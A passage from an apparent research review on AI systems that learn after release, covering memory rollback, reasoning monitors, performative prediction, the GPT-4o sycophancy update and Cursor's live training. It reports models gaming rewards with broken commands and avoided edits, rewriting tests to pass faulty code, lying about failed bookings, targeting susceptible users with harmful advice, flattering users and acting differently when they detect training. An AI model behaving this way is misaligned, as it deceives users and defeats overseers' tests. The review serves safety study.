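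Reading an agent's reasoning as it uses a memory may work better. Das and colleagues trained a monitor on the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, an open model, and had another model verify its warnings. Together, the two models caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. They caught about 89% of the failures that came from changes to memory but only 55% of those from tools, since a tool can do harm while the reasoning looks normal. This somewhat supports the view that memory is easier to check. The method requires access to the full reasoning, which some companies hide from their customers, and a model that doesn't disguise its reasoning.

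### Deleting an entry and undoing its effects

If only the memory store has changed, emptying it returns the agent to exactly the state that evaluators tested. Restoring a saved copy of the original checkpoint does the same for changed weights, so Lin and colleagues' contrast needs qualifying. Text has the advantage that a developer can delete one lesson and keep the rest.

Restoring an earlier copy of the store should also work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues in effect tested this on saved copies, and those with less history usually had lower failure rates. But the agent loses everything it has learned since the copy was made, so developers will usually prefer to delete only the entry that caused the trouble.

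However, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that deleting an entry once may not be enough, because summaries, search indexes, stored workflows and skills may still carry its influence. It argues that a rollback has to cover everything derived from the entry, though it acknowledges that the research it reviews gives reasons for this requirement but does not prove it.

The number of descendants can grow quickly. Suppose an agent has 100 notes, one of them bad. In each session it reads three notes at random and writes one new note. By the time it has 1,000 notes, about a third of them, on average, will descend from the bad note. Most of these would carry none of its influence, but the developer couldn't tell which. Deleting all of them would remove a third of the agent's notes, and deleting only the original might achieve very little. A log of which notes the agent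 had read when it wrote each new one would let the developer find the descendants, but wouldn't show which of them the bad note had influenced.

Shao and colleagues tried the milder remedy of telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%. In cases where shortcuts had earned good ratings, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add and is worth using, but it doesn't restore the original level of safety.

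Some effects of learning remain outside the memory store. Liang and colleagues gave agents with notes from the repair sessions 50 programs in which a safeguard was broken and a correct test revealed the fault. In one, a permission check gave an unknown user an administrator's rights. Agents with notes often rewrote the test so that it expected the faulty result. If a developer then emptied the agent's memory, the agent would be as safe as before, but the program would still contain the fault and the rewritten test. Any agent that later learned from that program would be learning from the mistake. A developer who wants to undo a lesson therefore has to keep a record of what the agent did while using that lesson.

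### Rollback tests and blind audits

Two experiments would do most to settle the disagreement. The first is a rollback test on agents that people have used for months. A company would keep daily copies of each agent's store and choose agents whose refusal rate had fallen since release. It would then make several versions of each one:

- one without the entry that seems to be responsible;
- one without that entry or anything that the log connects to it;
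- one with the store as it was before the entry appeared;
- one with an empty store.

Each version would get the same 1,000 harmful requests and a set of ordinary tasks, with learning switched off. The best comparison would be a twin agent with the same history except for the entry in question. Das and colleagues say that attributing a failure to one change requires such a twin, and with their own frozen agents they could only connect failures to the learning process as a whole. With 1,000 requests and a refusal rate near 95%, the company could reliably detect a difference of about three percentage points. If deleting the entry and its logged descendants brought the agent's refusal rate back to its twin's, and the agent kept most of its skill at ordinary tasks, developers could reasonably treat a bad memory as a fault they can repair. If only the older copy or the empty store worked, they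 would have to reset agents regularly and lose some or all of what the agents had learned.

In the second experiment, auditors would see only the agents' stores. They would get 100 pairs of stores, each pair from two agents with the same model and similar work, one of which had become unsafe, and would try to identify the unsafe agent. Someone who guessed would be right about 50 times, and would get 60 or more right less than 3% of the time. A second group would see the stores and could also question the agents. The company should include some pairs of stores that contain raw transcripts, and should repeat the audit after moving the same stores to a newer model.

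If the people who saw only the text did nearly as well as those who could test the agents, a developer could check most memory changes by reading them and test the agent only when a change looked doubtful. If they did little better than chance, the developer would have to retest the agent whenever its memory changed substantially, just as after a change to the weights.

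## What happens when users and the model itself shape the training signal?

The experiments on weights and memory mostly used data that researchers had chosen. In a live product, users supply the data, and what they supply depends partly on the model. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a check on earlier inputs is any evidence about an update driven by inputs nobody selected.

A developer who approves each version before release can argue that the source of the training data doesn't matter, because they test whatever model training produces. Critics reply that the test inputs usually come from people who were using the previous version. After release, people ask the new version different things and react to it differently, and the next update is trained on those reactions. The test could then accurately measure how the new version handles the earlier questions, but be poor evidence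 of how it will handle the new ones or what the model will learn from the new feedback.

### When a model changes its own training data

If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. If the bank retrains its model on these defaults, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one.

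Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears while that model is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss, or error, on a data point $z$. Repeated retraining is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model whenever

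$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss.

If two models are a distance $d$ apart, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. The slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance, so the minimum of the loss moves by at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)\,d$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below one, the distance between the models shrinks with each retraining. If it is one or more, retraining may not settle.

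Suppose a model predicts a single number with squared-error loss, so $\gamma/\beta = 1$. If raising the prediction by one unit raises the average outcome by 0.5 units, a prediction that starts 10 units from the stable value will be within 0.01 units of it after ten retrainings. If the average outcome rises by 1.1 units instead, the prediction will be about 26 units away after ten retrainings.

Data can also change abruptly in response to a model's predictions. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts congestion there and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts light traffic. A developer who retrains on yesterday's traffic will switch between the two forecasts forever, because each forecast causes the opposite traffic. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show why retraining can fail to settle without some limit on how sharply data respond to predictions.

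### Why neural networks fall outside the theorem

A strongly convex loss has exactly one lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex, because swapping two units in a hidden layer gives a different set of weights that makes exactly the same predictions. Perdomo and colleagues give a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, for which retraining bounces between two extremes however weakly the data respond to the model.

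*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) gets around this by measuring the distance between two models by their predictions instead of their weights. Common losses are strongly convex in the predictions, so retraining can settle on a stable model, or at least come close to one, even for a neural network. But the method needs a stricter limit on how the data may shift, under which no model may bring in a kind of input that never occurs under another model. Users could easily violate this condition by finding a new use for a chatbot.

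More recent theory doesn't need any limit on how the data respond. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, describe the early restrictions as "patently false in practice". For instance, doctors often treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can change the outcome abruptly. Without restrictions, a single stable model may not exist or may be intractable to find, but a stable mixture always exists if the developer can choose at random among several models. In the traffic example, an app could forecast just above the drivers' threshold half the time and just below it the other half. No single forecast would have a lower average error on the resulting mix of clear and crowded days.

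This still assumes a convex loss, which rules out language models, and it requires more releases as the number of parameters grows. Ignoring constants, a model with 1,000 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001 needs about 6,900 releases, or four years at Cursor's pace. So nobody has proved that a large language model will settle if it learns from its users, or shown that it won't.

The loop can also arise when a model trains on its own output, rather than through people's behaviour. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), earlier work found that repeated training on generated text can make a model degenerate, and that adding fresh human data or keeping the old data can prevent this. Keeping some data that the model didn't influence therefore makes the loop easier for a developer to control.

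### A stable model may still be unsafe

Even if retraining settles, that only means further retraining no longer changes the model. Suppose users accustomed to frank answers prefer frankness by 60% to 40%, and users accustomed to agreement prefer agreement by the same margin. Retraining on users' ratings then keeps a frank assistant frank and a flattering one flattering, so the developer's starting point determines which one users get.

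Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from the one with the lowest loss on the data its own predictions produce. In their example, a model predicts the flips of a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model gives one type of coin a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The model with the lowest loss predicts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. Its loss is lower because overstating the bias makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

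A model can sometimes score higher by changing the people who use it. Retraining on past data doesn't find this strategy because it treats the data as fixed, but reinforcement learning can find it if the reward depends on how a person reacts later in the conversation. A model that changes its users is a more serious problem than one that has to be updated as the data shift.

### The GPT-4o update

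On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained the causes a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several it already used in training. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

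The update generally did well in tests on stored questions, and the small group of users given the new version in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly" off, though they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company released the update because users had responded well.

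The comparison with users was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on ratings makes the model more agreeable, and testing by ratings makes that change look like an improvement. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

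By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A company working at Cursor's pace would have released about ten versions in those two days, each trained on users' reactions to the flattering versions before it.

The case only partly supports critics of testing models on past inputs. OpenAI's tests failed mainly because they measured the wrong things. A test for sycophancy on old conversations might well have caught the change, and the company has since added such tests and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. But staff examined this update as a single batch before release and had a tested version to return to, whereas a system that learned continuously from the same ratings would have had the same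 blind spot at every step.

### What Cursor's live training revealed

Cursor's models learn from how programmers behave, which is harder to please with flattery than a rating button. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the autocomplete model, Tab, learns when to make a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

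$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. A new checkpoint and the data for the next one take 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. Jain doesn't describe any test of each checkpoint before release.

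Cursor does test each checkpoint of Composer, its larger coding model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Cursor runs the checkpoint through sets of test tasks to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse, then releases it if the results are good. They mention no test of honesty or safety. In a comparison between versions, edits by the retrained model were 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

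Jackson and colleagues also report two cases in which the model gamed its reward. Composer uses tools, such as commands that read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model's command was invalid. The model therefore learned to issue a broken command on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a bad score. In the other case, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, its rate of editing would have fallen sharply.

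Both cases result from the same reward structure that makes Tab work, in which declining to act earns nothing and so is better than a likely penalty. That is the intended behaviour for an autocomplete model, but an assistant that avoids every difficult task is of little use. A comparison of user ratings might also miss the problem, since users rarely mind a polite question. Cursor noticed the decline in editing through monitoring and changed the reward, but it doesn't say how it found the broken commands.

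Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with gaming its reward. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users complain, and each complaint works like a bug report. The argument is good when users notice the fault. It is weaker for insecure code, which may work perfectly until somebody attacks it, and it fails for flattery, which users may reward.

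Live data have one clear advantage over simulated tests because they come from real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is simulated or real, and behaves differently during training than in use. Pre-release checks that rely on simulated tasks have the same weakness.

It isn't obvious how often a company should update its model. Cursor updates quickly so that the feedback comes from the model it is training. Feedback on an older model would make training harder and raise the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. But *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) warns that releasing versions too often could shift the data so much that learning fails to settle. Fast updates also leave less time to see how users have responded to the last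 change.

### Models that learned to manipulate susceptible users

The worst outcomes so far come from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

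Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. It also agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

In one of the experiments, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from hints in their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training. If 1% of a product's conversations concern personal problems and 2% of those involve a susceptible user, the harmful behaviour would appear in one conversation in 5,000. A random sample of 3,500 conversations would then have about a 50% chance of containing no examples of it.

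Neither of the remedies tested was reliable. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem. Using a separate model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but on the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

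The best way to find the behaviour was to have another model examine conversations like those used in training, because those conversations contain the hints that set it off. This caught open encouragement of harm but often missed subtle steering. This result gives some support to testing on yesterday's inputs, if they come from the live system and a grader judges the answers independently of the ratings. Only the developer can do this, since outsiders don't have the conversations.

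Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward harm, and they acknowledge that one setting was unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what a model can learn from bad feedback, but not how bad real feedback is.

### How strongly real people reward agreement

Later experiments with simulated audiences showed a weaker version of the same effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and told them to stay truthful. Harmful behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, but often from a low level. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 cases.

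Ratings from real people favour agreement much less than the ratings in Williams's simulations. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses from three datasets in which people chose their preferred answer. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons where people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share where they preferred the less agreeable one.

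| Dataset | Who chose | Margin overall | Margin when the user made an invalid moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, because users are often right. But Chatbot Arena's users, whose ratings are the closest of the three to live product feedback, rewarded agreement most strongly in a case where a good assistant would disagree. Who gives the feedback seems to matter a great deal, and a developer who trains on live ratings can't choose the raters.

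Ratings of a real assistant support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or make value-laden decisions for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had written for them, but a rating would already have recorded their satisfaction. The study is observational, and people who leave ratings may not be typical.

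Even a small preference can have a large effect if a developer trains on it again and again. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the model's answers before training. If a share $q$ of the answers agree with the user, this covariance is

$$q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{disagree}}\big),$$

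where $\bar r$ is the average reward for each kind of answer. Any positive gap between the averages therefore makes the model more agreeable. In a simple version, each update multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{g}$, where $g$ is the gap multiplied by the strength of the training. With $g = 0.1$, a model that agrees half the time would agree 52.5% of the time after one update and 95% after thirty. At Cursor's pace, that would take about six days.

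Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. Unless the developer can tell flattery from justified agreement, the penalty would also discourage the model from telling users when they are right.

Stored information about a user can increase inappropriate agreement without any training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text slightly reduced it. An assistant with memory may therefore become more agreeable as it learns about a user, and the user may rate it higher as a result.

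### Deliberate steering

Users can also give misleading feedback on purpose. Simulations by Williams and colleagues give a rough idea of how many users it takes to influence a model this way. Consistent ratings from 2% of users were enough to teach the model to behave harmfully towards those users, and the effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares. But these users were not attackers, and a real campaign might be less consistent or easier to spot.

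If a million people rate answers, 2% of them is 20,000, and a developer would have a reasonable chance of noticing so many accounts behaving alike. In a company of 200 employees with its own copy of the model, 2% is four people. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and other companies already sell customer-specific retraining, so the number of people needed to influence a model may fall as products become more specialised. A developer can limit how much each person's ratings count, which protects against one persistent user but not against a group.

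Defences have had mixed results. A thumbs-up has no content to inspect, so a filter has to judge the conversation it belongs to, and such filters only partly worked in Williams's simulations. In the earlier experiments, replay largely preserved refusals when some of the training data was harmful, but the security scanner in Hermes missed almost every attack on the agent's learning process. None of these experiments shows how little influence would be enough to work on a commercial system with several layers of defence.

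### Comparing tests with what happened next

The accounts from OpenAI and Cursor describe particular failures, so they don't show how often the tests were right. A published log of several hundred consecutive updates would be much better evidence. Before each release, the company would run its tests on both a fixed set of questions and a sample of the previous day's conversations, and record how much they predicted each behaviour would change. After release, it would measure the same behaviours in new conversations and publish the measurements alongside the predictions.

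As in the earlier comparisons with frozen copies, the company would need to keep a random group of users on an older version. Comparing the two groups would also show whether people ask the updated model different things. The strength of this effect is called sensitivity in the theory of performative prediction. The company could also check whether changes between versions were getting smaller, as they should if the loop is settling.

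Independent graders would have to judge the answers, because users' ratings are part of what the log is meant to check. The company would have to grade about 15,000 conversations for each version to detect a rise in sycophantic answers from 10% to 11%. This is practical only with automated graders that people regularly check.

The company could also use the log to find out how long a test stays useful, by comparing its predictions with behaviour one, ten and fifty updates later. If a test predicted the next version well but was no better than a guess ten updates later, the company would need to collect new test conversations at least every two days at Cursor's pace. To catch harm aimed at a few users, the graders should look at extra conversations, with consent, from people who seem vulnerable or unusually dependent on the assistant, since a random sample could miss these users for months.
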